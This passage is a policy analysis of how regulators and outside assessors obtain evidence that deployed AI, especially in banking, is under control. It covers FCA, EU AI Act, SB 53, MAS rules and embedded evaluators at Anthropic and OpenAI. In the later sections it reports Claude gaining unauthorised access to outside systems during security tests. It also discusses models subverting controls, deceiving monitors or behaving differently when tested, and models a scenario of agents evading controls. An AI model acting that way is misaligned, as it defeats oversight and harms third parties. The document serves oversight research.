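The October paper was published during a dispute over how financial regulators were handling AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises those regulators, criticised their "wait-and-see" approach and concluded that it was exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. As Ropes & Gray recount, the committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year on existing consumer protection rules and on the accountability and level of assurance required under the senior managers regime for harm from AI.

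The FCA met the deadline, but it still refuses to write rules specifically for AI. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, on the British government's website, supports this technology-neutral approach and says the problem lies in how accessible, consistent and practical the existing support is. One sound argument for neutrality is that a borrower suffers the same harm from a wrong refusal whether it came from a spreadsheet or a language model. Detailed rules also become outdated quickly, and a rule requiring firms to review 400 outputs a month could encourage managers to stop at 400.

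The argument is less convincing when the penalty falls on an individual. A bank can treat legal uncertainty as one risk among many, but a manager who misjudges it may lose their career. Ropes & Gray notes that uncertainty over who is responsible for third-party tools has already led some firms to hold back from using them. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the October findings shed little light on what regulators expect (Rundle, 2026).

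Other lawyers are more worried about punishment. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings that supervision and enforcement will follow failings the FCA found at more than 200 firms. LawFuel's analysis also predicts more supervisory scrutiny, though scrutiny often ends in a letter and a list of improvements. Law firms sell advice on both uncertainty and enforcement, so they have a commercial interest in these predictions. Mills had no advice to sell, however, and also asked for clarity on reasonable steps.

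The FCA already has the legal means to act. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) explains that a firm that does not understand how its models reach decisions, or does not monitor their outputs, could breach the FCA's principles on skill, care and diligence and on management and control. The October examples are not rules, but the FCA could use them to argue that a sensible manager would have known about a risk by late 2026. An article on Mondaq similarly observes that earlier examples for vulnerable customers in effect supplement the formal guidance.

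As a compromise, the FCA could publish anonymised case files showing what a manager knew each month, what the manager did, and whether supervisors considered it enough. Managers would learn more about reasonable steps from twenty such files than from another statement of principle, and the FCA would not need a new rulebook to publish them.

### Provider and deployer under EU law

According to Ropes & Gray, about a third of AI uses in financial services involve third parties. British rules place nearly all the responsibility for these systems on the regulated firm that uses them. The EU AI Act instead divides the duties between provider and deployer, and imposes them on organisations without naming a senior manager.

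| Task | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assesses the system against the high-risk requirements and documents it | Follows the instructions for use |
| Data | Manages the quality of training and test data | Ensures that input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data |
| Information | Describes the system's accuracy, limits and known risks | Tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them |
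| Human oversight | Builds or specifies the measures | Assigns competent people with authority |
| Monitoring | Runs the post-market monitoring system | Watches the system in operation and informs the provider |
| Faults | Corrects the system and reports serious incidents | Suspends use if the system presents a risk, and alerts the provider and the authority |

Most of these duties have yet to start. Dividing them this way makes sense because only the provider can retrain the model and only the bank can see how its loan officers use the score. But if the bank does not pass on what it sees, the provider will miss faults that appear only in use.

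A bank can also become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25, it becomes one if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a bank bought a general-purpose chatbot for drafting emails and its lending team started using it to score applicants, the bank would take on the provider's duties for a model whose training data it has never seen.

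Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers that covers the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source components are largely exempt. A bank that only buys the finished system is not a party to that agreement, so it has to negotiate its own access.

### What a buyer cannot see

The buyer of a third-party model usually cannot inspect the training data, the weights or the supplier's failed tests, and may not even know whose model is inside the product. Two vendors can sell products that run on the same model, and a bank that keeps one as a backup for the other would lose both in a single outage. Mills worried about the same dependence across the whole market.

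Accurate test results can mislead as well. Suppose a vendor tests its credit model on 50,000 applicants and reports an error rate of 2%. Only 1% of them were self-employed, and for that group the error rate was 10%. For everyone else it was about 1.9%. A lender with 40% self-employed applicants should expect:

0.6 × 1.9% + 0.4 × 10% ≈ 5.1%

The vendor reported its result truthfully, but this lender's error rate would be about two and a half times as high. The lender could work this out only if the vendor supplied results for each group.

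Buyers can detect some hidden changes without the supplier's help. A lender could save 200 past applications with the model's original decisions and rerun them every night. If an unannounced update changes 1% of decisions, the chance that it changes at least one of the 200 is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 300 applications, it is about 95%. The test works for a scorecard that always gives the same answer to the same input. For a language model, the lender would first have to measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. In either case, the test doesn't show whether the update made the system better or worse.

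### Contract terms that secure evidence

A bank has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Ropes & Gray recommend attention to incident notification, auditability, subcontractors and exit planning, among other terms. The details of these clauses matter a great deal for evidence of continuing control.

| Term | What the bank should ask for | A weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of new models, filters and standing instructions, and the right to stay on the old version while testing | Notice of "material" changes, with the supplier deciding what is material |
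| Test results | Results for each version by customer group, with sample sizes and known failures | One overall accuracy figure |
| Log access | Inputs, outputs and version numbers in a usable format, for as long as disputes usually take to emerge | Access "on reasonable request" to logs the supplier deletes after 30 days |
| Audit rights | Access for the bank, its auditors and its regulators, including to relevant subcontractors | A copy of a security certificate |
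| Incidents | Notice within a day, including faults found at other customers | Notice only of faults that affected this bank |
| Exit | Continued service and records during a move to another system | A refund |

The notice period should match the time the bank needs for testing. If a staged release takes two weeks of shadow running, a month at a 5% share and a month at larger shares, the bank needs nearly eleven weeks. With 30 days' notice, it would have to switch all its customers about halfway through the 5% stage. Urgent security fixes need an exception that lets the supplier act at once but requires it to explain the change and keep the previous version for comparison.

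Audit rights are expensive to use, and a bank without specialists may learn little from an audit. Several customers could share the cost of one independent assessment if it covers the version each of them runs and the ways each of them uses it.

Small firms often cannot negotiate with a large AI company. They can still record their own inputs and outputs, run the nightly test, and choose a supplier that lets customers stay on a fixed model version. If a supplier provides neither logs nor notice of changes, a firm can restrict the system to work where errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. It could also reasonably decline to use the system for lending, and a manager should record the reasons.

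A vendor might agree by contract to cover the bank's losses from a faulty update, but it cannot take the senior manager's place in an FCA investigation. Mills recommended that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers over critical third parties. Until regulators can oversee more suppliers directly, much of what they learn about a third-party model will depend on the terms the bank negotiated.

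## How regulators and outside assessors test the evidence

A bank that negotiates good access to its vendor's records still chooses which ones to show a supervisor. So the supervisor needs someone to check the bank's figures before relying on them, and the best check is often to repeat part of the work behind them.

Suppose a bank allows an error rate of up to 3% in letters from its AI system. Its reviewers read 400 letters and record 8 errors, a rate of 2%. An outside assessor then rereads 100 of the 392 letters that the reviewers passed and finds 3 more errors. If the reviewers missed errors at the same rate in the rest, they missed about 12 in all, and the true rate is about 5%. The assessor's sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3%, which is the bank's limit, to about 10%. An assessor who had read only the bank's review procedure would probably have found nothing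 wrong.

### Who does the checking

The table lists four kinds of checker, from the least independent of the firm to the most.

| Checker | What it can see | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Usually almost everything, including live systems and staff | The firm | The firm |
| Hired assessor | What the contract allows and the staff provide | The firm, which usually also picks the assessor | Usually the firm |
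| Assessor with standing access | Internal records, tools and staff over weeks or months, within agreed limits | Varies, and some accept no fee | The assessor, subject to the firm's redactions |
| Regulator with legal powers | What it can lawfully demand, including records the firm would rather keep private | Taxpayers, or compulsory fees from firms | The regulator, within confidentiality law |

Internal auditors can observe the lending team on any day. But their employer sets their pay, so it matters whether they report to a committee of the board or to the managers who run the system. Outsiders rarely see what they write, although Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published an internal review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's own models. Anthropic released it with two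 reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR had seen an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of the internal review, and had interviewed key employees.

A hired assessor is more independent but usually wants to be hired again. Under a useful variation in British law, the FCA can require a firm to commission a report from a "skilled person". The firm pays, but the FCA approves or appoints the reviewer and receives the report.

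Knowing who pays an assessor is not enough to judge its independence. Banks fund regulators such as the FCA and the OCC through fees, but a bank cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes the findings.

A nonprofit with no legal powers may tell the public more about a particular company than a bank examiner can, because American bank examination reports are confidential and a bank may not publish its own. Regulators more often release general lessons, as the FCA did when it drew on supervisory work for its October examples.

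### What public incident reports can show

People with no access to a firm have to rely on what becomes public when something goes wrong. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined how much evidence of control public incident reports contain. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to the control of deployed systems. After removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and similar cases, they had 480 incidents.

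They then used software to search the reports and the database's descriptive fields for signs that organisations had met nine provisions. The provisions came from the EU AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. For example, words about recalls, suspensions or shutdowns counted as evidence that someone had withdrawn a system. For each provision that applied, an incident could count as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

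| Finding | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No evidence of post-market monitoring (EU AI Act, Article 72) | 77.1% |
| No evidence of a serious incident report (EU AI Act, Article 73) | 82.9% of those where the authors applied it |
| Evidence of continuous monitoring (NIST framework) | 9.4% |
| Some recall, suspension or removal (NIST framework) | 57.5% |
| Someone outside the organisation detected the problem | 95.0% |

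On these figures, organisations were about six times as likely to withdraw a system as to leave visible evidence of monitoring it. They typically withdrew systems after harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

The study cannot establish how many organisations were monitoring their systems, because a news story about a wrongful arrest, for example, seldom says whether the police force monitored its system. If reports mentioned monitoring in only one of every ten cases where it existed, a true monitoring rate of 94% would produce the 9.4% figure. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation may reflect a limit of the reporting, but they still describe the 77.1% as non-compliance.

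A more basic problem with that label is that most of the incidents happened before Article 72 applied to anyone. The sample begins in 2020, the EU adopted the Act in 2024, and Article 72 has applied only since August 2026, with little for an authority to enforce before December 2027. The paper also applies the label to all 480 incidents, although the database covers the whole world and the article covers only high-risk systems within the Act's reach. The 77.1% therefore measures how often public reports lacked signs of something the law would later require, not how often anyone broke the law.

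The GDPR has applied since 2018, so it is a fairer test of compliance. But for 92.2% of the 219 incidents it covered, the reports contained too little evidence for a verdict. Only 0.4% of cases showed evidence of a data protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks that the GDPR requires before some kinds of processing. Organisations do not generally have to publish these assessments, so it is unsurprising that news reports rarely mention them. The percentage also seems to be based on a total that includes incidents the GDPR did not cover, since two cases out of 480 is 0.4%, while even one out of 219 would round to 0.5%.

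The study compared incidents that organisations found through their own monitoring with those that outsiders found. Under Article 72, it rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents as at least partially compliant, against 24 of the other 456. The authors warn that the internal group is small and probably comes from better-run organisations. A larger problem is that the comparison is partly circular. The coding scheme used the method of detection as one of its signs of monitoring, so an organisation that found its own problem would score well on Article 72 almost by definition.

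The keyword coding has not yet been compared with expert judgement. A keyword search could easily count "the company refused to suspend the tool" as a suspension.

The study does support the narrower claim that readers usually cannot tell from public reports of an AI failure whether anyone was monitoring the system. An outsider needs the organisation's records to find out.

### What California requires of frontier developers

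Those records are hardest to get from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They may use a model internally long before its release, they employ many of the people qualified to assess it, and they treat much of the evidence as a trade secret.

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Much of the law concerns catastrophic risk, which roughly means the risk of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

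| Duty | Who has it | Recipient and timing |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | Large developers | The public, with a yearly review and notice of material changes within 30 days |
| A transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public, by the time of release |
| A summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
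| A report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | The same office, within 15 days of discovery; a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The 15 days match the EU's maximum for most serious incidents. A large developer must also follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

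SB 53 does not require an independent audit. A large developer must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators in assessing a model, but it can apparently comply by disclosing that it involved none. The law also defines a critical safety incident fairly narrowly. It covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, though it separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer might therefore not have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's database without hurting anyone.

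*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, examines how to make SB 53 work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain the law as a response to a shortage of evidence, because legislating early may entrench bad policies but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain some power to check their claims.

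Verification needs the most work. The report calls for a stronger ecosystem of evaluators and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies choices California has to make early, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. A vague framework is hard to check because nobody can establish that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches, so California's choices could matter well beyond the state.

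Several contributors have a professional stake in the answers. One has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a fourth works for Transluce, a nonprofit that assesses AI developers from inside their offices. They have useful experience, but their ties are a reason to seek views from outside this small field.

### When low risk reflects weak capability

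Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is among the most detailed documents of its kind. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is in effect an assurance case built on eight claims. Anthropic claims, among other things, that the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's controls would probably prevent catastrophic harm.

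In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

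The review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such criticism, but readers cannot know whether it would have allowed a harsher verdict.

METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in May about an earlier report on whether Claude could automate research. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the evidence in that report alone. It agreed because other evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that the model was not capable enough.

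An absence of harm can therefore reflect a weak system instead of good control. Suppose a company's AI agents try to get around their controls in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. They have the skill to cause harm in 1% of those attempts, and the controls miss half of the skilled ones. Over 100,000 tasks, the company should expect:

100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 harmful events

A company with poor controls has about a 61% chance of seeing no harmful events. With excellent controls that missed only 1% of skilled attempts, the chance would be over 99%. Because a clean record is likely in both cases, it is weak evidence about which controls the company has. If the next model is skilled enough to succeed in half its attempts, the poor controls would let through about 25 harmful events over the same number of tasks.

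A bank's chatbot that cannot make payments will have no record of wrong payments, but this does not show that the bank could control the chatbot's payments if it were able to make them. Once the bank gives the chatbot access to customers' accounts, much of the earlier record is no longer relevant. The bank needs evidence about the controls themselves, such as the share of staged fraudulent payments that they block.

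### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An assessor who sees only a finished model or a written report cannot test a company's controls in this way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some serious risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. These risks also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use. Models can behave differently when they detect a test, which makes evidence from live use more valuable. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It does this kind of work itself, so it would benefit if companies agreed.

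Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside assessors access. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like" access. The team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can no longer veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require redactions of certain sensitive material.

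METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, finished that month, shows both the value of access and the drawbacks of redaction. The work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

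In its public report that August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording may have been accurate, but readers would not have known from it how close the figure was to two.

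In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if someone recognises it in time, but the public learned of this doubt more than three months later.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative about the speedup. METR could say that the redactions mattered, but not what they covered. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, especially for anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast, but it still leaves readers having to trust METR's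 judgement about the evidence they would most like to check.

OpenAI announced a narrower programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The published terms for two of the pilots differ in important ways.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, starting in early December |
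| Question | Do models try to subvert controls, and would anyone detect it? | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour? |
| Access | Training, tests and internal use, within set limits | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Publication | May explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work | May report which access requests OpenAI declined, but may not publish results on models that are only in internal use |

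Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

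The restriction on internal-only models matters most because Apollo Research thinks some of the worst risks may arise during internal use before release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had deceived its monitors, the board committee would learn of it, but the public would not hear about it from Transluce while the model stayed internal. A report without such a finding would not be reassuring, because readers could not tell whether Transluce had found nothing or was unable to publish what it found.

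Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo Research has already publicly criticised the access it was given. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave the assessors unable to reach a definitive finding. If the pilot ends without evidence of subversion, readers will at least know not to treat that as a clean result.

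*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase and intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

A stronger objection is that even generous access leaves the company in charge. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubted METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic later gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports, which answers part of this criticism. But METR still cannot order Anthropic to hand over a record or stop using a model, while a bank supervisor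 can do the equivalent at a bank. Comparing embedded assessors with resident bank examiners is therefore fair as a description of their access, but misleading about their power to enforce.

### Whether audits reward paperwork

Critics of auditing have long complained that it rewards paperwork. A firm that expects an assessor to ask for a policy, a risk register and committee minutes will produce excellent ones regardless of how its AI system behaves. Mumtaz and colleagues call this "governance theatre", in which firms produce more and more policy documents that nobody enforces.

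Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's charge that Anthropic did something like this by writing a "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its voluntary safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Companies need some flexibility when models change every few months, but an assessor who checked only whether Anthropic followed the weaker document would learn little about how it controls its models.

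The best response to the criticism that safety evidence is just paperwork is to give assessors direct access to records and systems. Even modest access can expose errors that don't show in a polished document. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. The mistake was minor, but the survey had few respondents, and Anthropic was using it as evidence that its model could not automate research.

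In a more important example, a request for transcripts exposed a gap in a company's own search for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation. In August, before METR had analysed anything, staff assembling transcripts for it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

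Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is far better evidence than a policy on incident detection, but the search could still have missed about half of any unknown incidents, since a search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four known ones about 5% of the time. An outside assessor could test it more thoroughly by planting a few hundred realistic incidents among the transcripts, much as a bank plants errors among its loan officers' cases.

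Access helps less when there is no agreement on what counts as proof. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". AI companies make few standardised safety claims that an assessor could confirm or refute, and good results on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to pass it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, similarly describe a lack of stable scientific consensus and find that emerging safety practices often do not fit established risk management methods. An embedded assessor can therefore offer a valuable, informed opinion, but it falls short of an audit.

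Most banks are in an easier position than frontier developers because they can make claims that an assessor can check against the records, such as "refusals stayed below 25% in every month this year" or "staff can stop the system within 20 minutes". The criticism that audits are just paperwork therefore applies less to an audit of a credit model than to one of a frontier developer's safety case, provided that the bank makes such claims and lets the assessor test them.

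Records are also stronger evidence when the supervisor chooses them. Suppose a supervisor picks 300 applications at random from a lender's full list and asks for the complete record of each decision within two days. If all 300 records are complete, the supervisor can use the rule of three to estimate that less than about 1% of all the records are incomplete. If the lender picks the 300, the supervisor can't draw that conclusion, because the lender could have left out the incomplete ones. The two-day deadline also gives staff little time to write records that should already exist.

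## Building the monitoring plan and evidence file before launch

Some evidence has to exist before the AI system starts work. Suppose a lender replaces its arrears staff with an AI assistant, and 16% of customers break their repayment plans within three months. To judge that figure, a regulator needs to know how many customers broke the plans that staff agreed. If it was 22%, the assistant is an improvement, and if it was 14%, the assistant is making things worse. The lender can probably recover the old figure from its payment ledger. It is much harder to find out later how many customers had agreed to payments they could not afford, because staff notes rarely list all of a person's bills. The lender could leave a random share of customers with human staff after launch for comparison, but by then its most experienced people may have left.

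Hospitals need baselines for the same reason. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning tool that failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis. To decide whether such a tool helps, a hospital also needs to know how many patients with sepsis its doctors found without it.

If no system records an event, or nobody writes down the reasons for a decision, that information is also lost. A customer can rarely add rights to a contract it has already signed.

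Thresholds lose much of their value if the people who set them have already seen the results. Suppose a lender decides that no more than 10% of payment plans should "fail" but does not define the word. Of 1,000 customers on plans, 170 miss at least one payment in the first 90 days, 110 miss one and do not catch up within a week, and 70 miss two. The failure rate could be 17%, 11% or 7%, and a manager could come to prefer the last definition in good faith, though it is the only one that meets the limit. To prove that it chose the definition before seeing the results, the lender can send a fingerprint of its monitoring plan to an outside timestamping service, as it might for its logs.

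Kandikatla and Radeljić have an organisation define performance indicators and alert thresholds when it sets a system's objectives, and include logging and audit needs in the system's specification.

### Article 72, Annex IV and the missing template

The EU AI Act makes a monitoring plan part of a high-risk system's technical documentation, which the provider must draw up before launch. Under Article 72, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources and must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

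Under Annex IV, the technical documentation includes the monitoring plan, the system's purpose, development and testing, the reasons its performance metrics are appropriate, its oversight measures and the changes over its lifetime. Ferrario recommends that providers describe the purpose precisely enough to test. "Helps customers in arrears" would fit almost any behaviour, but "proposes monthly payments to personal-loan customers up to 90 days behind" lets an assessor notice when the system starts handling mortgages.

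Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and the risk, but it sets no sample sizes, thresholds or reporting intervals. The monitoring is mainly meant to check whether the system continues to comply. On a narrow reading, a provider could satisfy the article without finding out whether customers were better off.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of its elements, by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus removed that requirement in July, and the Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, this gives providers more flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. That flexibility is more helpful to a bank that already monitors dozens of models than to a small provider that wanted a standard form. The template is due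 only three months before the main duties for credit scoring and other Annex III systems begin, so a provider that waits for it will have little time to collect baseline data.

Until then, medical device makers have a usable model. *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the Commission's Medical Device Coordination Group published guidance on device makers' surveillance plans on 19 December 2025. IPN's *MDCG 2025-10* summarises the guidance's steps as identifying sources, collecting data, analysing it, and drawing conclusions and deciding on actions. Of these steps, AI dashboards most often lack the last.

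For systems such as credit scoring, the Act lets financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance build the Article 72 elements into monitoring they already run, if that gives equivalent protection. Their financial supervisor will normally also enforce the Act, and it will have full access to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data.

### Singapore's inventory and materiality rating

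A firm needs to know which AI systems it has before it can write monitoring plans for them. MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, issued the final version of its AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and firms can phase them in (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the date for oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for life cycle controls and capability. MAS also holds firms accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*).

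The November 2025 draft called for a full AI inventory and a rating of each system's materiality, meaning how much it matters if the system goes wrong. Verdantix's *Singapore Authorities Consider Stepping Up AI Risk Oversight In The Financial Industry* gives the three rating factors as impact, complexity and reliance. A tool that summarises meetings would rate low on all three. An assistant that proposes repayment plans has a high impact, because a bad plan can leave someone without money for food.

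A lender's reliance on an AI assistant can rise even if nobody changes the system. At half an hour per customer, a lender without the assistant needs about 36 people to handle 10,000 customers in arrears a month. If it keeps only nine of them after launch, it depends on the assistant far more in the second year than in the first week. The lender should therefore repeat the rating when its staff numbers or software change.

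MAS's order makes sense for firms with many existing systems, since they need the inventory before they can decide which controls to build. It is less suitable for a new system, because a bank that launches one in late 2027 and leaves monitoring until October 2028 will have lost its baseline.

MAS has also released a toolkit with practical guidance and case studies from banks, insurers and other firms, described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on agentic AI.

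### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A vendor may offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as evidence of control. The certificate is useful evidence that an outside auditor found a working management system, with assigned roles, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for improvement. It does not certify that any particular AI system is accurate or safe, so a company could hold a valid certificate while its assistant proposed payments that customers could not afford.

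The buyer should read the certificate's scope, because the certificate may cover a different office or product. The buyer can also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company chose and explains why it left others out. The certificate does not give a provider the presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act that comes with a harmonised standard.

### Claims, arguments and doubts

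An assurance case connects records like these to something the organisation wants to prove. Engineers have long written them for railways, nuclear plants and aircraft. For an arrears assistant, part of one might read:

- Claim: the assistant's plans are no less affordable than those staff agreed before launch.
- Argument: reviewers recalculate a random sample of plans from customers' payslips and bank statements, using the same method as before launch.
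- Evidence: 12 of 400 staff plans were unaffordable, and the lender adds a sample of the assistant's plans every month.
- Known doubts: some customers leave out debts to relatives or refuse to send statements, and the sample is too small to detect a slight decline.

Without the argument, a supervisor would have to guess why a folder of results supports the claim. The doubts matter because people who write assurance cases usually want the claim to hold. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. A lender can make the same mistake less likely by asking someone outside the project to add doubts and by recording any it never resolved.

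*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, similarly recommends that firms write a conclusion for each important deployment. It would identify the system and its approved limits, the evidence, the remaining risks, the person who decided and the changes that would require a new assessment. The company has a commercial interest in assurance, but it is right that an assessment of the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under control.

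### A monitoring plan for an arrears assistant

A hypothetical EU lender wants an assistant to talk each month to 10,000 customers who have fallen behind on personal loans. The assistant will ask about income and essential spending, calculate what is left, and propose a monthly payment. The lender builds it on a rented language model and runs it under its own name, so it is both provider and deployer. In a typical month, about 6,000 customers will accept a plan, 2,500 will go to staff, and 1,500 will leave with neither.

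The lender's plan has seven measures, and the action for each starts when the measure reaches its threshold. The table lists owners by job title, but the real file would name each owner and a deputy.

| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Data source | Owner | Action | Keep data for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can afford their plans | Unaffordable plans in a random 300 a month | 15 | Conversations, payslips, bank statements | Head of arrears | Staff approve every plan until someone fixes the cause | 18 months |
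| Plans last | Plans with two missed payments in 90 days | 18% | Payment ledger | Head of credit risk | Propose lower payments | 6 years |
| Customers do not give up | Customers who leave with neither a plan nor a referral | 20% | Conversation log | Head of arrears | Phone a sample to find out why | 18 months |
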